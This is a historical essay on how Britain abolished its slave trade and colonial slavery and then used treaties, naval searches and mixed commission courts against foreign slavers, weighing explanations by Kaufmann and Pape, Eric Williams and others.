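Wilberforce could rely on about thirty members of the Commons, whom their opponents called "saints", and the planters and slave merchants could rely on roughly the same number, so the outcome depended on the other members. The table gives the main votes on abolition. The Commons figure for 1807 comes from HistoryNet, and the rest come from Anthis and Anthis.

| Year | Commons, for and against | What followed |
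|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 88–163 | Defeat |
| 1792 | 151–132, to end the trade in 1796 | The Lords delay the bill until it lapses |
| 1793 | 53–61 | Defeat |
| 1796 | 70–74 | Defeat |
| 1797 | 74–82 | Defeat |
| 1798 | 83–87 | Defeat |
| 1799 | 54–84 | Defeat |
| 1804 | 124–49 | The Lords postpone the bill |
| 1806 | 35–13, on the trade to foreign colonies only | The Lords agree, 43–18 |
| 1807 | 283–16 | The Lords had already agreed, 100–36 |

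The defeats of the later 1790s were narrow. In 1796 a handful of supporters missed the vote because they were at the opera, allegedly as guests of the bill's opponents. But the Lords would probably have stopped the bill anyway. The war with revolutionary France had made every reform suspect, and in 1795 the government restricted public meetings to fifty people. The abolitionist committees stopped meeting and the petitions ended. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the government suppressed the secular reform societies but not the churches on which the abolition movement depended. Pitt, the prime minister, let Wilberforce keep introducing bills and voted for them, but never made abolition government policy.

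By 1806, Napoleon had restored slavery, so abolition no longer looked like a French idea, and the victory at Trafalgar had made the British colonies safer. The union with Ireland had brought a hundred Irish members into the Commons, many of them sympathetic to the cause. Pitt died in January 1806, and his successor, Lord Grenville, was more committed to abolition and had more influence in the Lords. The Whig leader Charles James Fox, also an abolitionist, became foreign secretary.

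The lawyer James Stephen then suggested a tactic. Instead of the usual bill, the government introduced one that banned British subjects from supplying slaves to France and its allies, and presented it as a war measure. Wilberforce kept silent in the debate. Estimates of how much of the British trade the measure cut off range from a quarter to three-quarters. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* calls it a clever strategy that the opposition saw through only at the third reading, while Kaufmann and Pape think the pretence fooled no one. When a peer accused Grenville of disguising abolition, Grenville replied that if so, "I should be glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

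The slave trade became a major issue in the election that autumn. Even Liverpool, the largest slaving port, replaced Banastre Tarleton, the trade's best-known defender in the Commons, with a candidate who favoured abolition. Members who saw which way the vote would go changed sides, and the 1807 bill passed easily.

### The saintly logroll

Politicians logroll when they support each other's bills in turn. The abolitionists could not promise a block of votes in return for help, because their religion did not let them compromise on slavery and they disagreed among themselves about most other questions. Kaufmann and Pape call the bargain the abolitionists still managed to strike a "saintly logroll". The party in power accepted the cost of their programme and got in return only the credit for supporting a popular moral cause.

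This credit was valuable to both parties because earning it any other way would have required larger concessions. The Tories, who held power for most of the period, had to concede some reform or risk a build-up of revolutionary anger. Abolition frightened them less than a wider franchise or equal rights for Catholics, since most of its effects would be felt overseas. For the Whigs, abolition met less resistance than the rest of their programme. During the war, the Whigs thought the Tories were destroying English liberty and the Tories thought the Whigs were friends of France, so both preferred making concessions to the abolitionists to compromising with each other.

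Kaufmann and Pape derive three conditions from this.

1. The rulers are insecure. The more they fear losing power, the more they will pay for support.
2. The cause gives them legitimacy. It does so best if it is popular, answers a charge against them and leaves the balance of power at home undisturbed.
3. The moral minority can ally with more than one major party. A party has little reason to pay for supporters who have nowhere else to go.

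They illustrate the third condition with the American anti-abortion movement. It came close to the abolitionists in numbers and commitment, but it could not make this kind of bargain because it was at one end of the political spectrum.

The theory fits 1807 less well than Kaufmann and Pape suggest. They attribute that year's abolition to a Tory elite that needed legitimacy, but Fox's Whigs dominated the government that passed it, and Kaufmann and Pape themselves call it the first government determined to abolish the trade. Grenville and Fox acted at least partly from conviction, and they were in office because Pitt had died. The logroll better explains why so few Tories still resisted, and it fits the emancipation of 1833 much more closely.

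### Emancipation in 1833 and 1838

The slaves' treatment did not improve as hoped, and in 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, to free the slaves in the British colonies. By 1831 their national society had 1,300 local branches. That year slaves in Jamaica revolted, and the planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Baptist and Methodist churches. The reprisals disgusted much of the British public and made the planters direct enemies of the Dissenters.

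The Great Reform Act of 1832 then gave many Dissenters the vote. Even after the Act, only one man in seven could vote, but the new voters included much of the urban middle class. The three largest Dissenting groups were about 6 percent of adults, but Kaufmann and Pape cite an estimate that Dissenters made up 21 percent of the electorate. Anti-slavery societies asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation and published lists of those who refused. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats in the election that December.

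Even this Parliament was slow to act. Ministers set a date for their bill only after the abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton threatened to introduce his own. In May 1833 the societies delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters, and more than three hundred delegates marched to Downing Street. The resulting Act ended slavery in name, but required former slaves to work for their owners as "apprentices" for five to seven years. It also gave the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual revenue. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because, they argued, nobody could rightfully own a person. But Parliament, still full of landowners, did not want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation.

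Apprenticeship soon failed, because owners treated the apprentices no better than before and the apprentices no longer wanted to work under compulsion. In March 1838 the Commons voted 269 to 205 against ending it immediately, according to The Spectator's *Postscript*. Both parties' leaders opposed the motion. After another round of meetings and petitions, the government gave way, and apprenticeship ended that August.

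### Fear for England

A state that pays for a moral cause abroad grows weaker relative to its rivals. Kaufmann and Pape argue that even committed moralists will accept this only if they believe their own society is corrupt. If they thought it was just, they would want to keep it strong so that it could defend itself and do good later. Some British conservatives opposed abolition for this reason, although they agreed that slavery was wrong.

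The abolitionists thought their country was corrupt, and they believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. In the pamphlet that opened the campaign in 1783, Quakers asked, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?" Many people took the loss of the American colonies that year as a sign of God's anger. In 1807 James Stephen explained the danger from Napoleon as God's punishment too, and told his readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath".

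The law barred Dissenters from the universities and many public offices, and made them pay tithes to the Church of England. That church owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and its colonial clergy tolerated the planters' persecution of Dissenting missionaries. Dissenters therefore also saw slavery as part of an English problem, and the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as a single corrupt power.

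Fear of divine punishment could move Britons to act when sympathy for Africans had not. Most Britons had disapproved of slavery for decades without acting, because the victims were far away and abolition would be expensive. But divine punishment would fall on everyone in England, including people who cared nothing for Africans, and the ruin of the nation would be worse than any loss of trade.

Kaufmann and Pape probably go too far in giving concern for the slaves only a minor role. They themselves cite a 1789 petition from 769 Sheffield cutlers, who expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted to end the trade because it was inhumane. The campaign's best-known publicity, a poster of the slave ship *Brookes* printed in seven thousand copies, showed captives packed side by side below deck. Nearly a fifth of adult men signed the petitions of 1791–92, far more than the Dissenting churches could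 have supplied. Fear for England explains why a committed core would accept almost any sacrifice for half a century, but it explains less convincingly why hundreds of thousands of other people signed.

### Eric Williams and the economic explanation

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, proposed a very different explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain gave up its slave system because the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideology gained ground after American independence. Wyman-McCarthy separates these two claims in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profitability, while the claim about ideology has held up better.

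The historian Seymour Drescher did most to refute the claim of decline, in *Econocide*. As Anthis and Anthis report, he found that slavery mattered more to the British economy between 1790 and 1810 than at any time before or after. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. Decline followed abolition and partly resulted from it. Using figures from Drescher and David Eltis, another historian of the trade, Kaufmann and Pape show that sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

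Some evidence supports Williams. The economist Philip Coelho estimates that between 1768 and 1772 the West Indian colonies cost Britain £1 million a year more than they brought in. In 1807 a member of Parliament, William Young, calculated that the colonies' net income had fallen by half or more in ten years. Planters had borrowed to expand after the revolt in Saint-Domingue, and then produced more sugar than they could sell. The colonies could still be valuable to Britain while their owners were short of money, so this is not enough to support the claim of long-term decline, but it helps explain why the planters' lobby was so weak in 1806–07. According to HistoryNet, some West Indian planters also voted for the bill of 1806 because it denied slaves to their foreign competitors.

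The second part of Williams's argument needs qualifying too. Economic change was essential in the sense that industry and trade produced the urban middle class from which the abolitionists drew most of their members. But this does not mean that British capitalism needed slavery to end. In the 1840s, free trade conflicted directly with opposition to slavery, because free traders wanted to buy slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil.

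### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost to Britain for 1808–67 as follows.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Income from slaving voyages and from goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
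| Fall in exports to Britain's West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Income from shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, not the stated total of 1.78. The difference of 0.17 equals the row for the fall in exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left this row out to avoid double counting, since the row for slaving voyages already includes goods sold to slave traders, but they do not say so. Readers cannot check because the table's source is missing from the article's reference list.

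The historian Alan Lester makes the more serious objection that only the first row, 0.05 percent of national income, has anything to do with the cost of the navy's West Africa Squadron. British campaigners for a memorial to the squadron had claimed that it alone took 2 percent. The other rows are mostly income that Britain would have earned by continuing the slave trade and slavery. On either total, lost trade and customs revenue make up about four-fifths of the cost. The compensation went to British slave owners, many of whom lived in England, so much of it passed from one group of Britons to another. Lester also cites Eltis's finding that even at their peak, in the mid-1840s, the patrols used about 15 percent of the navy's active warships and nearly 10 percent of its men.

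Kaufmann and Pape ask why a state would act against its own material interests, so forgone profits still belong in the calculation. A government that bans a lucrative business makes its country poorer, whether or not the business was a crime. Opponents of abolition publicised these losses at every stage, so its supporters knew what they were giving up. The size of the losses is less certain. One peer argued in 1806 that the capital would easily find another use, and to the extent that it did, the real loss was smaller than the value of the trade that disappeared.

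But such losses are a poor measure of generosity, because a thief who stops stealing also loses income without giving his victims anything. Kaufmann and Pape rank the British campaign far above modern development aid, which averaged 0.23 percent of national income in rich countries from 1975 to 1996, excluding aid tied to purchases from the donor. If only direct spending and compensation count, the British figure is 0.14 percent, which is lower than the aid average. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

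The table also helps explain why Britain kept going. The largest losses followed from laws Parliament had already passed, and nobody had to vote for them again. Each new government had to find only the 0.05 percent for patrols, diplomacy and courts. Of the large costs, the high price of sugar was the easiest for Parliament to remove, and it did so in 1846.

### Why the policy lasted

From 1835 the abolitionists turned to the foreign slave trade, and governments of both parties did more and more to suppress it. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this partly to institutional habit. The Foreign Office had had a Slave Trade Department since 1821, a few committed abolitionists held senior posts, and Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for most of the 1830s, supported the cause. But they give more weight to the Dissenters' votes. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4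 to 16 percent of the national vote. Each voter who changed sides would close the gap by two votes, so a switch by 8 percent of the electorate, or about two-fifths of the Dissenters, would have closed even the widest gap, and a switch by a tenth of them would have closed the narrowest.

Their main example is from 1841, when Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed to lower the duty on foreign sugar. The duty kept out cheaper slave-grown sugar and cost British consumers more than £5 million a year. Most abolitionists opposed the change because it would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. The Conservatives moved a resolution against it that appealed to the country's "efforts and sacrifices" for abolition, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. On 18 May the government lost by 317 votes to 281. According to Gaunt, fifteen of its supporters voted with the Conservatives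 and eighteen stayed away. The Conservatives won the election that followed.

The vote is weaker evidence of the Dissenters' power than it looks, because the Conservatives had good reason to use the issue against the government. Their leader, Robert Peel, spent much of his speech attacking the government's budget deficits. The young William Gladstone spoke against slave-grown sugar, and The Spectator's *Postscript* reports that the former minister Lord Howick called him "the new Anti-Slavery advocate" and taunted him about the deaths of Black workers on his father's estate in Demerara. The abolitionists were also divided. The Anti-Slavery Society in Manchester, a centre of the free-trade movement, told a member of Parliament that it did not share the London society's view. Another member complained, in Hansard's *Sugar Duties*, that the resolution was partisan and contained no promise to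 keep slave-grown sugar out in future.

That complaint proved correct. Peel's government at first maintained that, because of the slave trade, ordinary commercial reasoning did not apply to sugar. But in 1846 a new Whig government proposed equal duties, and Lord Sandon, who had moved the resolution of 1841, supported the change. Kaufmann and Pape call this the only time an opposing mass movement defeated the abolitionists. Demand for cheap food had grown, and many Dissenters were free traders themselves. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply, and so did the demand for slaves, so British consumers were helping to finance the trade that Britain was paying for warships to stop.

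William Hutt, a free-trade Liberal, also wanted the patrols to end. On 19 March 1850 he asked the Commons to release Britain from the treaties that required it to keep a squadron off Africa. His speech, in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, drew on an 1839 letter in which Lord John Russell, then colonial secretary and by 1850 prime minister, had doubted that the entire navy could suppress the slave trade. Russell now called about 160 Liberal members to Downing Street and, The Spectator reported, told them he would resign if Hutt won. The motion failed by 232 votes to 154.

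*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) breaks the vote down by party. The Liberals supported the squadron by 176 to 48, the Conservatives who had followed Peel over free trade supported it by 23 to 17, and the Protectionist Conservatives opposed it by 89 to 33. If forty of the Liberals who supported the squadron had changed sides, the vote would have gone against it. At least one Liberal, Charles Lushington, admitted that he stayed away because he feared a Protectionist government.

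Kaufmann and Pape's explanation fits poorly here. The Spectator's *News of the Week* remarked that ministers could hardly be acting from fear of the anti-slavery party, which had "much diminished in power" and mostly opposed the use of force anyway. The magazine wanted the squadron withdrawn, so it had a motive to belittle the abolitionists. But the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society did oppose the use of force. Its many Quaker members were pacifists, and it rejected the naval patrols. By 1850 the policy seems to have depended more on Russell and Palmerston's convictions, national prestige and party discipline than on Dissenting voters. The Dissenters had led the state to adopt a policy that its leaders were now unwilling to abandon. Hutt was still pressing the matter in 1858, again without success.

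### Independent centres inside Britain

The abolitionists depended on several bodies inside Britain that could each take their own position on the slave trade. The Dissenting churches chose their own ministers and raised their own money, so a movement based on them could survive the repression of the 1790s. Newspapers had been free to print parliamentary speeches since 1771. People without the vote could petition, including the women who signed in 1833. The saintly logroll also requires rival parties, because a ruler without competitors has no reason to make concessions to a minority in exchange for legitimacy.

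The same divisions also helped the campaign's opponents. The Lords held up abolition for fifteen years after the Commons first voted for it, and Hutt used a Commons committee to build his case against the squadron. In 1817 a British judge ruled that the navy had no general right to search foreign ships in peacetime.

In Denmark, a few ministers and a king were enough to ban the slave trade. But the Danish government did not have to maintain a costly campaign abroad for decades, as Britain's did. France shows how quickly a single ruler could reverse a reform. In Britain, the ministers who wanted cheaper sugar in 1841 faced an opposition ready to bring them down over it, and the change took another five years. Because British governments faced organised rivals at home, Britain's persistence gives much less reason to expect the same from a power whose rulers face none.

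## The treaties, searches and courts Britain used against other states

Organised rivals at home kept British governments committed to suppressing the foreign slave trade, but in December 1817 a British court held that the navy had no right to interfere with foreign ships in peacetime.

### *Le Louis* and the choice of flags

The case of *Le Louis* concerned a French slave ship that the British navy seized in 1816. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, meaning that its owner forfeited it. On appeal, Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty and the leading authority on naval captures, reversed the decision.

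Scott reasoned that all states are equal, so all have an equal right to sail the open sea without interruption. A state at war may stop neutral ships, because it has to keep supplies from its enemy, and anyone may stop pirates, who are the enemies of every country. But Britain and France were at peace, and slave traders were not pirates, since they did not plunder coasts and ships indiscriminately. France had outlawed the trade and promised Britain as much by treaty, but it had not given Britain the power to enforce the ban. Without a right to search the ship, the navy had no right to seize it for what the search revealed. Scott admitted that abolition would now require the agreement of all the maritime states, but he still refused to approve "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force".

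In peacetime, only a ship's own state, or another state with that state's permission, could legally stop it. Slavers of every nation could therefore protect themselves with papers, genuine or forged, from a single state without a search treaty, and all the other treaties lost most of their value.

Slave traders switched flags to avoid being searched. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, describes ships that carried both French and Portuguese papers. They raised the Portuguese flag when a French warship appeared, because France had no right to search Portuguese ships, and the French flag when a British warship appeared. When Spain accepted stricter terms in 1835, the number of slavers under the Spanish flag fell and the number under the Portuguese flag rose steeply. Martinez cautions that the whole trade was growing in those years, so the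 treaty may not explain all of the rise. Later, many slavers sailed without a flag, which allowed any warship to stop them but made it harder for their home countries to prosecute the crews.

Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary who worked longest on the problem, told a Commons committee in 1848 that the Americans could not defeat the system alone if every other state joined it, and that the trade would practically end if Spain and Brazil honoured their treaties. He argued that a flag protected slavers only at sea. They still had to land their captives and sell them in Cuba or Brazil, where the authorities could act without searching ships. One refusing state could therefore keep the sea route open only as long as the importing governments tolerated the landings.

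### Wartime seizures and the Vienna declaration

Until 1815 Britain was at war, so its warships could stop neutral merchant ships to look for enemy goods, and they used the same right to look for slaves. In 1810 the appeal court for naval captures ruled on the *Amedie*, an American ship taken with 105 captives on the way to Cuba. The court accepted that Britain could not legislate for other countries. But Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, so the court presumed it illegal unless the owner could prove that the law of his own country allowed it. The *Amedie*'s American owner could not prove this because Congress had banned the trade. In 1813 the judge Sir William Scott returned the *Diana* to its Swedish owner because the Swedish government had authorised the voyage.

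In principle, then, even the wartime method reached only traders whose own governments had already banned the trade, so British courts were enforcing other states' bans as well as Britain's. In practice, captains also seized Portuguese and Spanish ships on doubtful grounds, and Britain later paid compensation for many of them. Martinez's yearly figures add up to 173 slaving voyages that ended in these courts from 1808 to 1816. They never made up more than a fifth of the known voyages in any year.

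Peace ended Britain's right to stop neutral ships but gave it a chance to bargain for abolition. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, wasted his first chance with an 1814 treaty that let France resume slaving for five years. More than 750,000 people, about one in sixteen of the population, signed petitions against the treaty. Castlereagh privately disliked forcing abolition on other nations and wrote that "Morals were never well taught by the sword", but after the petitions he had to press for it. He offered France money or a West Indian island and Spain a loan of ten million dollars, but both refused.

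At the Congress of Vienna, where the European powers settled the terms of peace, Austria, Prussia and Russia supported Britain, but none of them had a significant maritime empire. On 8 February 1815 eight powers declared the slave trade repugnant to humanity and universal morality, but left each state to decide when to give it up. Napoleon did more a few weeks later when, back from exile and apparently hoping for British support, he banned the French trade outright. After his defeat, the restored king did the same.

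In 1818 Russia proposed an international police force with its own warships and judges, drawn from all "civilized" states. British ministers thought the plan too novel and too complicated. The other powers rejected a British proposal for a general right of search because they feared that Britain would misuse it. A common force would have shared the policing of the sea among many states. Instead Britain made separate treaties with one state after another, and Martinez compares the result to a wheel with Britain at the hub.

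### The price of consent

Portugal, which depended on British money and protection, gave way first. In 1815 it agreed to ban the trade north of the equator. In return, Britain promised £300,000 for ships it had wrongly seized and cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan. A further treaty in July 1817 added searches and joint courts. The concession was limited because most Portuguese slavers were bound for Brazil, which lies mainly south of the equator, and could go on trading there legally.

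Spain signed a treaty in September 1817 in exchange for £400,000. Spain banned the trade north of the equator at once and everywhere from May 1820. The Netherlands, which needed little persuasion, followed in 1818. Brazil, newly independent of Portugal, accepted similar terms in 1826 in exchange for British recognition.

A writer in *The Times* asked why England should pay Spain "for performing an act of humanity and justice". The sums were far below what Spain and Portugal would have lost by ending the trade, so both governments probably expected to keep most of the trade. But the payments gave Britain a grievance, and for decades its diplomats reminded both countries that they had taken money in advance for their cooperation.

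Between 1817 and 1845 Britain signed some 45 treaties against the slave trade with at least 31 partners. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, a legal history of the Anglo-Brazilian treaty, calls the main provisions of these agreements a "triple formula". Each side's warships could visit and search the other's merchant ships, detain those carrying slaves and bring them before a court with judges from both countries. Many of Britain's partners accepted only part of the formula. The rights were mutual on paper, but British warships made the great majority of the captures.

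### From capture to judgment

The treaties regulated searches closely. Only an officer ranked lieutenant or above could conduct one, and searches were usually forbidden within cannon-shot of the shore. An officer who seized a ship wrongly could be personally liable for the damages. If the court upheld a capture, the officer and his crew shared in the proceeds of the ship and received a bounty for each captive. By 1844 the rules were so complicated that the navy's handbook on them ran to 556 pages.

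A case before one of the joint courts, known as mixed commissions, went through five steps.

1. The boarding officer recorded the condition of the ship, took its papers and gave the master a signed list of them. A small crew from the warship then sailed the captured vessel to the nearest court, normally with the captives still on board.
2. The captor handed in the papers and a sworn statement. The court's registrar summoned anyone with a claim to the ship and put a standard list of questions to witnesses from both crews. The court rarely heard the captives.
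3. Two judges, one from each country, read the file and heard representatives of the captor and the owner.
4. If the judges disagreed, the court chose one of two arbitrators by lot, again one from each country, to cast the deciding vote. Neither side could appeal.
5. If the court condemned the ship, officials auctioned it, the two governments shared the proceeds and the captives received certificates of freedom. If the court acquitted it, the owner took back both the ship and the captives and could claim compensation.

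The treaties called for a decision within about twenty days, but some cases took months. The courts had no power to punish the crew. They sometimes sent sailors home for trial, but courts in the slave-trading countries routinely acquitted them.

Martinez gives the results for five places where these courts sat.

| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 |
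| Havana | 48 | 7 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 |

Sierra Leone was a British colony close to where the navy mainly searched for slave ships, and its governors supported the court. The public in Havana and Rio was hostile. One man who had represented British captors in Rio gave up the work after a threat that he would be "waylaid and murdered".

The mixed commissions freed almost 80,000 people according to Martinez, while Brito cites a newer estimate of 86,012. The courts dealt with about 19 percent of all known slaving voyages in 1830–45, and with 39 percent of those that set out in 1835. These shares are probably too high, because court records are one of the main sources historians use to identify voyages.

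### Empty ships and the equipment clause

Under the first treaties, a warship could detain a slave ship only if there were captives on board. A naval captain who found an empty ship with shackles and a slave deck off the African coast had to let it go and wait for it to load, which it usually did at night. Some traders threw captives overboard when a warship came near, to keep the courts from condemning their ships.

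The remedy was the equipment clause, which listed signs that a ship had been fitted out for slaving. They included hatches with open gratings, spare planks for an extra deck, shackles, an oversized cooking boiler, and more water or rice than the crew could need. Any one of these was enough to condemn an empty ship unless the owner could prove a lawful purpose. The clause shifted the burden of proof to the owner, as the judges had done in the *Amedie*, but with the consent of the owner's government. The mixed commissions condemned at least 225 ships without captives on board.

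States accepted the clause at very different times, so the same ship could be seized under one flag but not under another. The table shows how far Britain's powers extended over each state's ships.

| Flag | British right of search | Empty ships liable | Who tried the ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | From 1818 | From 1823 | Mixed commissions |
| Spanish | From 1817 | From 1835 | Mixed commissions |
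| Portuguese | From 1817, at first only north of the equator | From 1839 by British Act, from 1842 by treaty | Mixed commissions; British courts under the Act |
| Brazilian | 1826–45 by treaty, then by British Act | From 1839, on the British judges' reading of the treaty | Mixed commissions; British courts from 1845 |
| French | 1831–45, in certain zones | From 1833 | French courts |
| American | From 1862 | Not before 1862 | Mixed commissions, which never heard a case |

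The case of the *Maria da Gloria* shows one of the gaps in the treaties. A British warship captured it with more than four hundred captives on board and brought it to the court at Rio, which declined the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. A prize crew then took the ship and captives back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. The British judges there released it in 1834 because the navy had caught it south of the equator. They wrote to Palmerston, "As men, our feelings have been greatly distressed". The ship set out for the Americas again with its captives.

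Palmerston told the judges at Rio that they had misapplied the law by letting the ship go. The owner was a merchant living in Rio, and the law of nations determined a merchant's nationality by residence, not by birth or by the flag on his ship. The judges in Sierra Leone later used this test to condemn ships with Portuguese flags and papers as Spanish, and even a few ships under American colours. This partly defeated flag-switching without a new treaty.

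Britain went further with Brazil, whose legislature had never ratified an equipment clause. In 1839 the British judges in Rio and Sierra Leone began condemning Brazilian slave ships anyway, even with no captives aboard, on a new reading of the old treaty. When a Brazilian judge objected, an arbitrator chosen by lot decided the case. Martinez, who admires the courts, concedes that the Brazilians probably had the better legal argument.

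### The Acts of 1839 and 1845

Portugal would not agree to an equipment clause or to searches south of the equator. In 1839 Palmerston gave up negotiating and got Parliament to pass an Act authorising the navy to seize Portuguese slavers, with or without slaves aboard. The Act also covered slavers that could not prove they belonged to any nation. Britain's colonial admiralty courts tried the ships without a Portuguese judge.

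An Act of Parliament could not change Portugal's rights under the law of nations, which Scott had explained in 1817, but could only require British courts to condemn the ships despite those rights. Britain justified this by saying that Portugal had broken promises it had been paid for. The Act worked quickly. Slavers began to abandon the Portuguese flag, and in 1842 Portugal signed a comprehensive treaty with the clause it had refused for years. Parliament then repealed the Act's provisions on Portuguese ships.

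In March 1845, Brazil's government gave notice that the right of search under the 1826 treaty had expired. British ministers had expected this. Bethell (1966), in *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, cites a Foreign Office memorandum of the previous November that compared Brazil's position with that of Portugal in 1839. One clause of the treaty remained in force, in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading by its subjects as piracy. Lord Aberdeen, now foreign secretary, based a second Act on that clause, and British courts alone began to try Brazilian slavers.

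Aberdeen was usually the more legalistic of the two foreign secretaries, and his case was better than Palmerston's in one respect, because it rested on a clause that Brazil had signed. But Scott had held that slave trading was not piracy under the general law of nations, so Aberdeen's case depended entirely on that clause, which Brazil had accepted to gain recognition as a state. Aberdeen's Act gave the navy legal cover for its attacks in Brazilian harbours in 1850.

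From 1839 captors increasingly took slave ships to purely British courts, and the mixed commissions declined. Brito reports that mixed commissions tried only 572 of 1,635 slave ships condemned between 1808 and 1867. British courts acting alone freed 73,000 people.

### French and American refusals

Parliament passed no such Act against France or the United States. Both had navies, and Britain had recently fought wars against both.

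France never joined the mixed commissions. In 1831 it agreed to mutual searches in certain zones, on condition that French courts tried French ships. In 1845, after protests at home, it suspended these searches. A new treaty committed France to station its own squadron off the African coast, and allowed a British officer to board a ship under the French flag only if he suspected that the flag was false. France later narrowed this right further. Under instructions of 1859, the British had to give two warnings before sending a man aboard, and he could look only at the ship's papers.

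The United States and Britain quarrelled over the same distinction between checking a ship's flag and searching the ship. Before the War of 1812, British officers had forced American sailors into the Royal Navy, and Americans did not want the British boarding their ships again. President James Monroe also considered the mixed commissions incompatible with the Constitution. In 1824 he accepted a treaty that would have treated slave trading as piracy, but the Senate attached conditions that Britain rejected.

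The naval officers off West Africa were more willing to cooperate. In March 1840 the British and American commanders there agreed to hand over any slavers they caught under each other's flags. The US government disavowed the agreement in 1841.

Later that year Aberdeen tried a new argument. He conceded that Britain had no right to search American ships, but claimed that it had a "right of visit", which needed no treaty, to check whether a ship under American colours was really American. Without such a check, a Spanish slaver could escape by raising an American flag. But an officer had to board the ship to learn its nationality, and if it was American, he had already done what the United States said he had no right to do. American lawyers replied that no treaty, judgment or textbook separated a visit from a search. The Uruguayan jurist Carlos Calvo later surveyed the question and sided with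 the Americans, as did most of the European authorities he cited.

Britain kept the claim but retreated in practice. In December 1841 the Admiralty ordered its officers not to interfere with American ships, whether or not they had slaves on board, and to board a ship flying the American flag only when they had reason to think the flag was false. In 1842 the United States promised to keep its own squadron off Africa, but it did not accept mutual searches until 1862.

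The two refusals had different effects. Martinez finds that few slavers used the French flag after 1831, and that this did not change when the searches stopped in 1845, because France was by then enforcing its own ban. The American navy caught 103 slavers between 1837 and 1862, but for many years American law did not cover empty ships, so a slaver could sail to Africa under the American flag, safe from the British, and switch flags once it had captives aboard. Refusing British searches did little harm unless the state also failed to police its own ships thoroughly.

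### Different treaties for different peoples

Britain offered different terms to different treaty partners. Keene (2007), in *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, compares its treaties with European maritime powers, the new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa, and chiefs on the West African coast. Keene finds that each partner's strength had some influence on the terms, but that a legal doctrine from the late eighteenth century mattered more. The doctrine made treaties a central source of international law and divided the world into a "family of civilized nations" and "barbarous peoples".

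In their treaties with Britain, Spain and Portugal obtained, at least on paper, a right to search British ships and a judge on the court. Chile, Argentina, Uruguay, Bolivia and Ecuador signed similar treaties around 1840, but did not want courts on their own soil and named no judges to the ones in Sierra Leone. Haiti accepted the French type of treaty, under which its own courts tried its own ships. In the seven African agreements that Brito counts before 1845, chiefs promised to stop the export of slaves. According to Palmerston, treaties with chiefs also allowed Britain and France to enforce the ban in the chiefs' territory.

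Chiefs did not always sign treaties freely. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman, who as a young officer had commanded the prize crew of the *Maria da Gloria*, landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a kidnapped British subject and her baby. There he induced the local chief to sign a treaty against the slave trade and to help burn the Spanish traders' storehouses. Parliament rewarded Denman and his men with £4,000. Aberdeen then circulated legal advice that such raids broke international law, and the trade at Gallinas resumed.

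Brito notes that the language of civilisation came to dominate policy on the slave trade only in the second half of the century. Brito thinks treaties also appealed to Britain in the early years for more practical reasons. They reduced the risk of war by settling in advance what the navy could do, and they spared Britain from inventing exceptions to the freedom of the seas that rivals could use against British shipping.

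Keene's doctrine explains what kind of treaty Britain offered a state, but not what happened when a state refused. Portugal and Brazil belonged to the "civilized" family and had signed full treaties with joint courts, yet Britain overrode their objections while backing down before France and the United States. Belonging to that family entitled a state to be asked for its consent, but only a strong state could rely on Britain to accept its refusal.

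### A human rights regime or legal coercion

Martinez calls the mixed commissions the first international human rights courts. They were permanent, had judges from different countries, applied international law for a humanitarian purpose and directly freed more people than any human rights court since. Martinez argues that Britain found it could not succeed by force alone and had to persuade other states to accept binding rules, but grants that the rules would have failed without British military and economic power.

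Brito objects that the courts judged ships, not people. The captives had no legal standing, and their freedom depended on whether the navy had captured the ship lawfully. The only individual right anyone could claim in these courts was the right of property. An owner who won could recover the captives and demand compensation for those who had died in the meantime. Historians of the British Empire such as Lauren Benton and Lisa Ford go further and describe the whole campaign as legal imperialism.

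The courts did give weaker states some power. When a member of Parliament asked in 1818 why British courts should not try the ships, Castlereagh answered that foreign states would never submit to British courts in peacetime. At Rio the court released 14 of the 39 ships it judged. But the judges on both sides took instructions from their governments, so they were not independent in the modern sense. The Foreign Office corrected its judges on points of law and once on the colour of their ink.

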